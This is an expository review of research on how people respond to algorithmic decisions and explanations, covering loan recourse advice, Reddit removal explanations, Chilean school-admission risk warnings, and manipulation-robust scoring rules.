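In a simulation by Ceccon and colleagues, applicants sometimes fail to make the advised changes, wait before reapplying, or drop out. Dropping out becomes more likely with each refusal and when the advice demands more. Advice to reach the most recent cut-off worked for only about 40% of those who followed it in full and reapplied. The researchers trained a program to set a higher target, so that the advice would remain valid for a chosen period of up to five rounds.

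Ceccon and colleagues judged the advice by two measures. Feasibility is the share of advised people who made all the recommended changes and reapplied. Reliability is the share of those reapplicants who were then accepted. If 30 of 100 advised loan applicants made the changes and reapplied, and 24 of them were accepted, feasibility would be 30% and reliability 80%. Multiplying the two gives the 24% of advised applicants who succeeded. The researchers included feasibility because a program could otherwise achieve perfect reliability with advice that almost nobody could follow.

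The program could push reliability above 80%, but feasibility fell as reliability rose, and fell further when the advice had to last longer. One drawback of durable advice is therefore that fewer people manage to follow it. How many fewer depends on the dropout and success rates, which the researchers assumed and only records of real applicants could supply.

Both simulations keep the scoring model fixed, but lenders change theirs in practice. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy report from a nonprofit that tests financial technology, notes that a lender may have refined its model or changed its business strategy by the time someone reapplies, and that the person may apply to a different company. The report suggests that advice may need to reflect general patterns in credit data instead of the details of one model. It also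 says lenders would probably want protection from liability before promising anything, in case an applicant follows the advice and is refused again.

### Whether lenders' tools can find a route to approval

FinRegLab also worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to test software that lenders might use to write such advice. They applied tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several open-source tools to a range of credit models.

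In one set of tests, researchers checked whether the tools could identify the features that mattered most to a refused applicant's score. They altered the features a tool named and checked whether the predicted risk moved more than when they altered random ones. They also checked whether people who were alike on the named features had similar predicted risks. Some tools identified the important features reliably and others did not, and the tools differed most on complex models.

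Finding changes that would lead to approval was harder. FinRegLab asked the companies to recommend actions, preferably no more than four, that would help each refused consumer meet the approval threshold within a year. The recommendations averaged about eight changes per consumer, even for relatively simple models. For models with hundreds of features, approval required many changes, or changes that were large compared with the variation in the data.

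The sample was not limited to people who had narrowly missed the threshold, who FinRegLab says might have needed fewer changes. For the others, eight changes would not fit in a letter that lists four reasons, and the car loan study suggests that few people would be willing to attempt them. The test ended with the recommendations, so it does not show whether consumers could have carried them out.

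FinRegLab also gives examples of accurate reasons that make poor advice. A past bankruptcy may be the main reason for a refusal, but it stays on a credit report for seven to ten years. In another example, a model treats late mortgage payments as much riskier when the balance is large. A borrower whose letter lists both the late payments and the balance might rush to pay down the mortgage, fall behind on other loans and still be unable to get credit.

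### Predicted and recorded improvement in a heart disease study

A dataset that follows real people for years may still support only a simulated result. *Personalized Cardiovascular Disease Risk Mitigation via Longitudinal Inverse Classification* (Lash and Street, 2020) used data from a long-running American heart disease study that examined the same people repeatedly. The data covered 12,223 people at the first visit, 11,057 at the second and 9,883 at the third. After each visit, between 231 and 249 of them developed cardiovascular disease before the next one.

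Lash and Street trained models to predict the disease from each visit's measurements. They then used software to find the changes in diet, exercise, smoking and drinking that would lower each person's predicted risk the most. They gave each change a weight and limited the total so that the software wouldn't recommend a complete change of lifestyle. A second model estimated how things people can't change directly, such as blood pressure, would respond to those changes.

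The researchers tested whether early changes have lasting benefits by replacing people's real habits at the later visits with the recommended ones and predicting their risk again. Average predicted risk fell at both the second and third visits. A new round of recommendations at the second visit lowered predicted risk further at that visit but made little difference by the third. Lash and Street conclude that changes adopted early are about as beneficial as repeated ones.

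But no participant received the recommendations, and the predicted benefit assumes that everyone followed them. It also assumes that a habit linked to lower risk in the data would lower the risk of anyone who adopted it. So although the study uses records of real people over several years, it shows how the models' predictions change when the inputs change.

Where the same records include later visits that measured the same habits again, researchers could instead find people who had cut down on smoking by the second visit, match them with similar people who had not, and compare how many in each group fell ill by the third. They would still have to deal with selection, because people who manage to cut down may also be better off or less stressed than those who don't.

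## What users do after learning why a post was removed

On Reddit, a discussion site made up of more than a million communities called subreddits, posts are public, and so are many of the explanations for removing them. Researchers can therefore follow the same users from a removal to their next attempt. Nobody has published a similar record of what refused loan applicants do after reading the lender's letter. Trying again is also much easier on Reddit than reapplying for a loan, since a user can often fix a post in minutes.

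### How Reddit removes posts

Volunteer moderators run each subreddit and write its rules. They remove some posts by hand and leave others to AutoModerator, a tool that acts on patterns they set, such as a banned word or an account that is too new. Moderators removed more than 204 million posts in the first half of 2025, according to the university news article *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026).

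Reddit does not automatically tell the author. The post stays visible on her own profile page, so she may wait for replies to something nobody else can find. Moderators who want to explain a removal can do it in three ways:

- a public comment under the removed post
- a private message to the author
- a flair, which is a short label attached to the post

Moderators can write the explanation themselves or have a bot post it. A flair reading "Off-topic" works like a reason code, while a comment telling the author to add a source and post again is a directive explanation.

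### What users say just after a removal

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) sent Reddit users a survey within hours of their posts being removed and analysed 907 responses. Of the respondents, 42% learned of the removal from the survey invitation.

Only 360 people (40%) said they had received an explanation. It came as a comment for 208 of them, a private message for 130 and a flair for 22. Half of the recipients thought a bot had sent it, a fifth thought a person had, and the rest could not tell.

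People who had received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair. They were also more likely to say they would post in the subreddit again, but this association was much weaker. Neither the form of the explanation nor its apparent source made a significant difference to either answer. People found a removal fairer when the explanation told them something new, but they were no more likely to say they would post again.

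Clear rules were more strongly associated with wanting to return. Users who had read the rules beforehand tended to find the removal less fair, perhaps because some of them thought they had complied. One user had spent half an hour on a post that, as far as they could see, broke no rules.

In their written answers, 37% of respondents said they did not understand why the moderators had removed their post, and 3% said they now understood better how to post successfully. These figures include people who received no explanation. Only 8% of the people contacted replied. The survey measured people's stated willingness to return, so researchers have to look at later posts to find out whether they did.

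### Explained and unexplained removals

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied removal explanations using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. They sorted the explanations with software that groups texts by vocabulary, and found that many taught the community's norms. They then used regression models, which relate an outcome to several factors at once, to examine how explanations were linked to users' later posts and removals.

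Users who received an explanation had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots in this respect. Users who received explanations also posted less afterwards, as Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023) point out in *Bystanders of Online Moderation* when they compare their results with the 2019 study.

*Balancing Acts*, a newer study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, covers about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group's behaviour with the change in another's over the same period. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts got more upvotes. Alsup reports that both effects were stronger when the user had received an explanation or guidelines.

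Upvotes are useful evidence because a user can have fewer posts removed without writing better ones. She might game AutoModerator by avoiding the words that trigger it, or post in a subreddit with looser rules. More upvotes suggest that at least some people wrote posts that readers liked better.

### Who gets an explanation and who comes back

Moderators do not choose at random which users get an explanation. In a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter about the 2019 study *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, a volunteer moderator of two large subreddits said they had become more selective about explaining "in the interests of time and sanity", partly because some users argued over every decision. Another commenter asked whether explanations change behaviour or whether moderators get good at spotting the people who will respond well.

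In a hypothetical subreddit, moderators remove posts by 100 newcomers who misread a rule and 100 habitual troublemakers. Whether or not moderators explain these removals, they will remove the next post of 10% of the newcomers and 50% of the troublemakers. If moderators explain mostly to newcomers, users who receive explanations will be less likely to have their next post removed than users who don't, even though the explanations have no effect.

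| | Newcomers | Troublemakers | Next post removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 80 | 20 | 18 of 100 |
| Not explained | 20 | 80 | 42 of 100 |

The explained group has fewer than half as many later removals, although the explanations had no effect. As with records of borrowers who reapply, researchers can correct for this only if the data show who the troublemakers are. A moderator may have judged that from the tone of a post, which the data may not record.

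Users who leave also distort the figures, as refused applicants who never reapply distort a lender's. If moderators choose at random whom to explain removals to, and the explanation teaches nobody anything but embarrasses 15 people into leaving, the figures for users who received an explanation could still differ from the figures for those who didn't.

| | Explained | Not explained |
|---|---|---|
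| Removed users | 100 | 100 |
| Posted again | 45 | 60 |
| New post stayed up | 36 | 42 |
| New post removed | 9 | 18 |
| Removals among those who posted again | 20% | 30% |

The removal rate falls by a third because nine of the 15 users who left would have broken a rule again. The other six would have posted something acceptable, so fewer people end up with a post that stays up. This leaves users worse off, although moderators have less work. Users who received explanations in the 2019 study did post less, so some of the fall in removals may have happened this way.

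Some studies handle selection better, but they test the removal more than the explanation. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examines ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. After a removal, users broke fewer rules, wrote less toxic comments, took part more and did better in the arguments, so a simple before-and-after comparison made removal look very beneficial.

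People may break a rule on an unusually bad day and then return to normal whether or not their comment is removed. The researchers therefore used the delay before removal to separate its effect from the user's circumstances when they wrote the comment. Only the drop in rule-breaking remained after this correction. If the same held for explanations, the evidence would be stronger that they reduce violations than that they make people better or happier contributors.

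On Facebook, software scores comments for rule-breaking and acts on those above a cut-off. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, a study of 412 million comments, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) compared comments just above the cut-off with those just below it. These comments are much alike, so differences in what users do next are probably due to the software's action. Deleting a comment reduced both its author's later rule-breaking and their commenting in general. Users were still breaking fewer rules after their commenting had recovered, so people leaving can't fully explain the drop in rule-breaking.

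Facebook notified commenters when it deleted their comments, but not when it hid them. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports that hiding comments had no significant effect on what commenters did later. This makes sense, since people can't learn from a decision they don't know about. But deletion is also harsher than hiding, so the notice may not account for the whole difference. A deletion notice also gives people less information than an explanation of which rule the comment broke and how to fix it.

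### Bots, moderators and the wording of the message

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of removal explanations. It covers 11.8 million explained removals on Reddit from January 2021 to December 2025, affecting 9.3 million users in about 61,000 subreddits. Because every user in the data got an explanation, the study compares kinds of explanation and can't show whether giving one is better than giving none.

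Zhou and colleagues used usernames to sort the accounts that gave the explanations into bots, moderators' personal accounts and "modteam" accounts, which speak for a subreddit's moderators as a group. A bot with an ordinary name would therefore count as a person.

They then scored each user from 0 to 1 for self-censorship, which they define as a sharp fall in posting after the removal. A user who posts as often as before scores about 0.07, one who posts half as often scores 0.16, and one who posts about a sixth as often scores 0.5.

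| Source of explanation | Explained removals | Subreddits | Share for account problems | Self-censorship, compared with bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 10.2 million | 51,738 | 55% | |
| Personal accounts | 1.1 million | 7,964 | 15% | +0.072 |
| Modteam accounts | 0.6 million | 1,559 | 18% | +0.085 |

Users reduce their posting least when a bot explains the removal. The gap between bots and modteam accounts is nearly as large as the difference between posting as much as before and posting half as much. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people see a bot's message as a rule applied impersonally, whereas a modteam account is neither clearly a person nor clearly a machine, which makes an appeal seem hopeless. This is a hypothesis, because they did not ask users how they felt.

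Bots also explain different removals than people do. More than half of their explanations concern account problems, such as an account being too new or having too few points from other users' votes. These users have done nothing shameful and only need to wait or take part more. The gap between bots and people remained within each kind of violation, and was wider for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. But even within one kind, bots tend to catch posts that match a pattern, leaving moderators with those that need judgement. The modteam accounts also come from only 1,559 subreddits, which may be stricter or less friendly than others.

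The study's other main result is that bots produce more "compliance". Zhou and colleagues count a user as compliant if she neither cut back sharply on posting nor had an unusually high share of later posts removed. Most users had no later removals, so high compliance largely means low self-censorship. The differences in later removals between the three sources were negligible, which agrees with the 2019 finding that human explainers are no better than bots at preventing them. A subreddit that can't spare moderators' time would therefore lose little by letting a bot explain routine cases.

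Self-censorship also varied with the kind of violation, averaging 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content and 0.081 after removals for formatting mistakes. Both averages are modest. An ordinary user in an ordinary month would probably score about 0.12, based on a rough calculation from the spread of posting rates that Zhou and colleagues report for Reddit as a whole.

These averages may also exclude people who never posted again. The score uses the logarithm of later posts divided by earlier ones, which has no finite value when there are no later posts. If those people were counted as full self-censors, with a score of 1, an average of 0.081 would mean that at most 8% of users stopped posting after a formatting removal. That seems low for a site where many people post only occasionally, so the averages probably exclude many of the people who left.

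For wording, Zhou and colleagues measured features of each message, such as its length and warmth, and related them to later removals:

- Longer, more elaborate messages went with more repeat removals, especially after low-quality or harmful posts.
- Warm or positive messages generally went with fewer.
- Messages that addressed the user directly and positively went with less self-censorship but more repeat removals.
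- Messages with more logical connectives went with fewer repeat removals after formatting mistakes, but more after account problems.

The last result is the most useful for deciding what to explain. A user who learns why her title has the wrong format can correct it at once, but even a careful explanation of the minimum account age gives her nothing to do. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording with source or violation, and only 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Moderators may also write longer messages to users who are already causing more trouble.

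### People who see someone else's explanation

A public comment explaining a removal also reaches people whose own posts stayed up. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha studied such bystanders in two very large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science, using 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months. They found 636 public explanations from June 2022 and identified everyone who had commented in those threads, except the people whose posts had been removed. They then compared 9,732 bystanders with about 323,000 users who had not commented in any such thread but had similar vocabulary and similar histories of posting, votes received and earlier removals.

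| Change among bystanders, relative to the comparison group | r/AskReddit | r/science |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments per day | +0.45 | +0.025 |
| Share of activity that is comments | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Share of posts removed | no significant change | no significant change |

The researchers conclude that public explanations encourage people to take part, perhaps by showing that someone looks after the community. Because a removed post has one author and many readers, they argue that increased participation among readers could outweigh the drop in posting among authors who receive explanations.

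The way the researchers chose the bystanders gives reason for caution. They had no record of who had read an explanation, so they counted anyone who commented in the thread as a bystander. These commenters were all active in June 2022, while the comparison users only had to have posted in the previous six months, and some had probably lost interest by June. Bystanders would then post more afterwards than the comparison users even if no one had read the explanation, and some bystanders had in fact left the thread before it appeared.

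That objection does not apply to removals in the same way, and bystanders had as many posts removed as everyone else. *Balancing Acts* reports that seeing other people's posts removed strengthened the improvement, but this was among users who had lost a post of their own. People may pay attention to the rules mainly after breaking one, which would explain both results. The Facebook study found less rule-breaking among other participants after a deletion in threads of 20 comments or fewer, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to the deletion keeping the conversation from derailing.

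Hiding toxic content from users does not seem to make them much less likely to write it either. Grüning and Katsaros ran a randomised trial with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. For half of them, the site hid posts and comments that software had scored as toxic. Those users saw 95% fewer offensive posts than the others, but they wrote just as many offensive posts and comments.

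### Fewer removals or more successful posts

Moderators benefit when users break fewer rules, but that doesn't always mean users get what they posted for. One respondent to the 2019 survey, who is autistic and finds writing such posts a great effort, had asked for advice in a subreddit about disability. If she never posts again, the moderators' figures improve, but she still has no advice. Later removals and posting rates are therefore poor measures of whether users get what they wanted. A better measure is whether a user's next post stays up and people respond to it.

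*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) uses measures of this kind in a randomised experiment on Reddit with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits over 63 days. It tests Post Guidance, a tool that gives users an explanation before a post is removed instead of afterwards. Moderators write rules, and the tool checks a post against them while the user is drafting it. If the draft breaks a rule, the tool can show the user a message, block the post or flag it for the moderators.

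Users with the tool made more posts that were still up after 72 hours. Other people engaged more with their posts, and moderators had fewer reports to review by hand. The tool did not affect how active the posters were afterwards, so these gains did not come from driving people away.

This experiment is the strongest evidence from Reddit that telling people which rule they are breaking gets them a better result, because the people who were told were chosen at random. It doesn't show that the same message would work after a removal, when the user has already lost her audience and may be annoyed. Some messages also wouldn't help, since a user whose account is too new can't fix that by editing a draft. A subreddit could test whether explanations help after a removal by having AutoModerator explain a random half of its removals, then counting how many users in each half, including those who leave,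 go on to publish a post that stays up.

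## Warnings to school applicants about their chances

Before applications close, some school systems warn families whose children may not get a place. Reddit users with Post Guidance similarly learned that a draft broke a rule while they could still edit it. The school warnings include a predicted outcome but almost no reasons for it.

### How a child ends up without a place

In a centralised system, each family ranks schools on one platform and an algorithm assigns the places. Many systems use a method called deferred acceptance:

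1. Every child applies to the top school on the family's list.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected children apply to the next school on their lists. Each school compares them with the children it is holding, and may drop someone it kept earlier.
4. The process stops when no rejected child has a school left to try.

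In Chile, siblings of current pupils and a few other groups have priority, and a lottery decides among everyone else. A child gets no place in that round if every school on their list rejects them.

Families' beliefs about their chances of admission guide when they stop looking for schools, as Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) show in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*. Those beliefs matter even though families can list schools in the order they like them without a popular first choice hurting their child's chances at the second. Economists call this strategy-proof, and they have argued that it spares families from having to know their chances.

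Getting to know a school can take visits and phone calls. An extra school at the bottom of the list matters only if all the others reject the child, so a family that feels sure of a place has little reason to look for more schools. In a survey of 48,929 Chilean applicants, the most common reason for not adding schools was that the family expected a place at one already listed.

Many applicants misjudged their chances. Those who ran some risk of getting no place put their chance of getting one at 76% on average, when it was 44%. A family with that average belief expects to need an extra school 24% of the time, when the true figure is 56%, so finding one seems less than half as useful as it is. Even applicants with almost no chance of a place put it at nearly 70%. Sallie Mae's borrowers, by contrast, underestimated their credit scores more often than they overestimated them.

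### The pop-up in Chile

Chile's platform estimated each application's risk of getting no place by simulating the assignment 500 times. The simulations used the applications received so far or, in the first days, those from the year before. If the risk was above 30%, a pop-up appeared as soon as the family clicked submit. Families read that many others were applying to the same schools, that there were not enough places for everyone, and that they should consider adding schools. The pop-up did not recommend particular schools, and families could still submit the list unchanged.

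A family with a 31% risk got the warning and a family with a 29% risk did not, although their situations were almost identical. Arteaga and colleagues could therefore treat the warning as almost random for families near the cutoff. They compared about 41,500 applicants from 2018 to 2020 whose risk was within ten points of the cutoff.

| Outcome | Effect of the warning on all warned families near the cutoff | Effect on families that added a school because of it |
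|---|---|---|
| Added at least one school | +21.6 percentage points | |
| Number of schools added | +0.34 | +1.6 |
| Risk of no place | −3.3 points | −15.5 points |
| Got a place at a listed school | +3.8 points | +17.8 points |

About 20% of families just below the cutoff, who received no warning, added a school. For every 1,000 families warned, about 216 more added a school and 38 more children got a place. The 15.5-point fall in risk is 58% of the average risk just below the cutoff.

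The right-hand column divides each effect by the share of families that added a school because of the warning, much as Homonoff and colleagues did for borrowers who looked at their scores. The method is safer here because a warning can hardly affect a child's place unless the family changes its list, whereas a lender's email may also work as a reminder.

Around 97% of children enrolled somewhere with or without the warning, because families can take leftover places later. The warning did change which school they went to. Children whose families added schools to their applications went to schools whose teaching raised test scores by an extra 0.10 standard deviations, a result that only just reached statistical significance. These schools were also more likely to charge fees, and the average monthly fee rose by $9 from a base of $22.

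A randomised trial in 2020 tested the warning on families further from the cutoff. Three days before the deadline, 10,000 randomly chosen applicants whose lists were still risky got an extra warning by WhatsApp, and about 8,000 others did not. The message raised the share who added a school by 4.4 percentage points, and those who responded cut their risk by 30 percentage points. The response was smaller than the response to the pop-up, probably because these families had already left their lists risky after earlier warnings. Families with risks well above 30% responded too.

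### A prediction or a prompt

The pop-up might have worked only because it prompted families to reconsider their choices. Chile's education ministry had tried such a prompt in 2016, with text messages that encouraged families to list more schools but contained no information about risk. The messages raised the share of families adding a school by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most recipients faced almost no risk, so they had little reason to respond, but the effect was also insignificant among those who did face some risk.

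In a 2021 trial, some families received a warning about their own application and others received a warning about applicants in general. The general warning had about half the effect of the personal one.

The personal warnings also lowered families' estimates of their chances. In the survey, families just above the cutoff rated their chance of getting into their first-choice school 4.9 points lower than families just below it did. They liked that school just as much, so the warning does not seem to have made it less appealing.

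New Haven, Connecticut, emailed applicants whose risk of not getting a place was above 50%, with a link to a simulator where they could test other lists. Near the cutoff, the email led 13.8% to add a school, and these families cut their risk by 42%. The district also emailed a random half of the lower-risk applicants, recommending the simulator without a warning. That email had no effect, but because these families were at lower risk, the result is little guide to how a recommendation alone would affect high-risk families.

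Requiring families to list more schools worked less well than telling them why they should. Chile required many applicants to name at least two schools. Among applicants offered a place at their second school, those who had been required to add it were 10 percentage points less likely to enrol than those who had listed two from the start. This may be partly because families that want only one school are harder to please.

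### University applicants and later trials

Chilean universities also admit students through a central system. Applicants rank programmes, each a subject at a particular university, and get in according to test scores and school grades. They could list up to ten until 2023, when the education ministry raised the limit to 20. Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, gave early applicants personal websites two days into the five-day application window. They randomly varied what the websites showed:

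- general facts about the listed programmes, in some cases with suggested subjects
- the same facts, plus the scores of the first and last students admitted in the past two years, next to the applicant's own score
- all of these facts and scores, plus alerts about the applicant's chances, such as a red mark beside a programme where the chance of admission was below 1%

The alerts addressed both overconfidence and underconfidence. Applicants who might not get a place were advised to add safer programmes, and those almost certain to get their first choice were told they might aim higher. In an earlier survey, 31% of applicants with room on their lists had left out the programme they most wanted, and 8% of those would have had some chance of getting in.

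| Outcome | No information on chances | Change with past scores | Change with past scores and alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their list | 13.5% | +1.3 points | +1.4 points |
| Got a place, when the original list would have won none | 2.8% | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Got a place ranked higher than the original list would have won | 3.3% | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Gained in either way and was in the same programme two years later | 2.1% | +0.2 | +0.7 |

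The 1.2-point gain, which Larroucau and colleagues describe as a 44% increase, means that 12 more students per 1,000 got a place when they would otherwise have had none. It is just short of statistical significance at the usual level after correction for the number of outcomes. The evidence for the gain that lasted two years is stronger. Showing applicants only past scores led them to change their lists just as often but did not measurably improve their results. This suggests that applicants needed help working out their chances from the scores, although the difference between the two groups could be random. The results cover only the 28.5% of applicants who opened their websites.

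In 2023 the ministry offered the websites to early applicants nationwide, with cutoffs calculated from applications already received. Larroucau and colleagues sent a random group a WhatsApp message encouraging them to visit the site. Among applicants whose original lists would not have earned them a place, opening the site because of the message raised the chance of getting one by 3.5 percentage points, from a base of 6.0%. A new scoring scale had made the previous year's cutoffs useless, so applicants may have needed the information more than usual.

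The school warnings have had mixed results outside Chile. Arteaga, Elacqua and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating at Scale*, tested them in Tacna, Peru, and Manta, Ecuador. In Tacna, families added 0.35 schools on average in 2022, almost the same as in Chile. In Manta, the effects were marginal. Families there received a link to a report containing the warning instead of a separate WhatsApp warning, and they had fewer schools nearby.

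### Why a prediction was enough

Adding a school to an application lets a family seek an alternative before any school rejects the child. The family changes nothing about the child, so it doesn't need to know why a particular school might reject them. A refused loan applicant who is four points short will remain so until something in her file changes. A prediction doesn't tell her what needs to change, but it could help her choose a different lender before she applies.

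The warnings were easy to act on because they came before the deadline, when a family could still add any number of schools at no charge. Afterwards, it had to choose among the schools with places left. Adding a school also took only a few clicks, at least for families that already knew of another acceptable one. Chilean families with more schools nearby added more of them, and the weak results in Manta fit this pattern. Finally, the prediction was about the list the family had just submitted, so the family could not assume that the warning was meant for someone else.

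Personalization is the only feature of these warnings that has been tested directly, in the 2021 trial. No experiment has randomized whether people receive the same warning before or after a decision, or varied how easily they could act on it.

### When places are fixed

A child who gains a place at a full school takes it from another child. In Chile, on average, 42% of the places in an applicant's area were still empty after the first round, and many children therefore gained places without displacing anyone. Among families that added schools because of the pop-up, 57% of the fall in risk came from schools with empty places. If that share also applies to the 38 extra children placed per 1,000 warnings, about 22 filled empty places and 16 took places that other children would have had.

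Some of those other children will have got in further down their own lists, so the loss is probably smaller than 16. But the comparison at the cutoff can't measure it. Families just below 30% compete for the same schools as the warned families just above, and if they lose places to those families, the warning looks more effective than it is.

Larroucau and colleagues tested whether students who changed their lists took places from others by rerunning the university assignment with the original lists of everyone who saw scores or alerts. The changes had left fewer than 0.5% of students in the other groups worse off, partly because a fifth of all places went unfilled and partly because the students who gained were spread over 910 programmes, typically one to a programme.

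The gain shrinks as more applicants get the alerts. In a simulation that gave them to all early applicants, the share of students who gained a place after initially having none rose by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 in the trial. The simulation may overstate the competition for places because it copied the lists of a limited set of students. The larger gains in the 2023 rollout don't resolve how much the gain shrinks, because that study also compared students competing for the same places.

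*Your Recourse, My Loss* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) describes the general problem, which is that recourse software finds each person's easiest route to approval as if nobody else were following advice. Suppose three refused applicants could each qualify at lender A or lender B. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the applicant would have to change less.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
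|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Applicant 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Lender A is the easiest route for all three applicants, which gives a total of 2.4. But if A can fund only one loan and B two, everyone who follows this advice will compete for a single loan. The best achievable total is then 2.0, with applicant 3 at A and the others at B. Applicant 3 gets A's loan, even though she is the furthest from qualifying there, because her alternative is the worst. Khotanlou and colleagues call the 0.4 difference the welfare gap.

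If there are at least as many loans as applicants, moving loans between lenders can close the gap, here by letting lender A fund all three applicants. If there are fewer, some applicants won't get a loan, however good the advice. In a test with 200 people from a credit dataset and 15 models acting as lenders, the best assignment reached 84% of the ideal total, and moving loans raised this to 100%. No real applicants took part, and the method assumes that a central planner assigns applicants to lenders. School systems already have such a planner, but they can't easily move places between schools.

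School systems can control how many families get the same advice. Since the 2024–25 admissions cycle, New York City has shown high school applicants whether their chance at each programme is high (at least 99%), medium or low (under 1%). In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of also recommending good nearby programmes to every student from certain middle schools who had a high chance of getting in. As more students took the advice, acceptance rates fell steeply, even for those told they were almost certain to get in. Students with the fewest good programmes nearby fared worst.

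The researchers therefore capped the number of students who would receive each recommendation, and tested the capped version in a randomised trial in 2025–26. Of the 444 students who got recommendations, 16.4% listed a recommended programme, while 10.5% of the 822 others listed one that they would have been recommended. In the first group 5.6% ended up at such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. All the students who listed a recommended programme but did not end up there got one they had ranked higher, so no recommended programme rejected any of them. But 444 students spread across a city's high schools would probably have faced few rejections even without the cap, so the evidence that the cap prevents crowding comes mainly from the simulations.

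## What people change when they learn the scoring rule

The school warnings gave families a prediction about their own applications. An organisation could go further and publish its full rule, but few do, partly because they fear people will game it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, describe two common defences against gaming. One is to use only facts that people supposedly can't manipulate. This throws away useful information, since people can change most things with some effort or expense. The other is to keep the rule secret and re-estimate it from time to time.

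Keeping a scoring rule secret prevents gaming only until somebody figures out the rule. In 2015 Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had used 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender's approvals for several months, then taken $30,000 in a day. Secrecy also keeps honest applicants from learning the rule, which they might have used to improve.

People who learn a scoring rule may improve what it is meant to measure instead of gaming it. An exam, for example, can lead students to learn the subject, as their teachers want. Sometimes the same action could be either. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed the hope of a bigger digital loan among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. A customer who keeps those savings is better able to repay a loan, while one who withdraws them as soon as the loan arrives has only gamed the measure.

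Three field studies show what happens when people learn something about a rule:

| Country | Who learned about the rule | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Users of a phone app | The full formula |
| Colombia | Municipal officials | The full formula |
| Indonesia | Households | Which possessions the government asked about |

### How far people shift their behaviour

Björkegren and colleagues assume that people weigh the reward for changing a behaviour against the trouble of changing it. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and a person shifts that behaviour by s units from its natural level. The trouble grows with the square of the shift, at a rate c that is higher for behaviours that are harder to change:

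net gain = β × s − ½ × c × s²

One more unit of shift gains her the weight β and takes c × s in extra effort, where c is the effort parameter. She stops where the two are equal, so her best shift is s = β/c.

| Weight | Cost | Shift | Extra reward | Trouble | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Under these assumptions, the trouble always uses up half of the extra reward.

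Gaming harms the organisation mainly because some people find a behaviour easier to change than others do. If everyone found it equally hard, every score would rise by the same amount, and the organisation could raise its cut-off to match. But if two people naturally behave alike and one has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 6, their scores will end up 7.5 points apart. That gap reflects only how easily each can game the rule, so it is useful to the organisation only if the people it wants to select also happen to be better at gaming.

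To correct for this, the researchers first estimate how hard each behaviour is to change, then choose the weights that will predict best after people have responded. This usually means giving less weight to behaviours that are easy to change.

A simulation illustrates the method with one behaviour that deserves a weight of about 3. Half of the simulated people can change it at a cost of 1 and half at a cost of 0.1, so they shift it by 3 or 30 units and inflate their scores by 9 or 90 points. This gaming raises the average squared error of a standard rule from 0.25 to about 4,200. Re-estimating the rule from the gamed data doesn't help. The new rule gives that behaviour almost no weight, so people stop changing it and game the others, and the next estimate restores the original weight. The adjusted rule cuts the weight to 0.29 and has an error of about 7 after gaming, but it would do worse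 than the standard rule if nobody gamed anything.

### Paying Kenyans for how they used their phones

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and an estimated 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding in 2018. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a study of 1,557 adults in Nairobi. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid its users.

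In the first part of the experiment, the app paid people for one behaviour at a time, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each call they received that week. From this, the researchers estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. The right-hand column applies the formula to a reward of one cent per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Predicted weekly shift for one cent per unit |
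|---|---|---|
| Sending texts | 0.035 | 29 texts |
| Making calls | 0.48 | 2 calls |
| Receiving calls | 1.11 | 1 call |
| Lengthening the average evening call | 19,761 | far less than a second |

People who rated their technical skills as advanced found their behaviour about 9% easier to change. Individuals varied much more than that, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change as someone at the 10th.

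An organisation that guesses these costs instead of measuring them may get them badly wrong. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 171 people, including academics in related fields and American online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond. The paper's 2026 online appendix lists the results for seven behaviours. The predictions implied costs between 3.8 and 5.9, whereas the measured costs ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. The respondents overestimated the cost of sending texts about a hundredfold.

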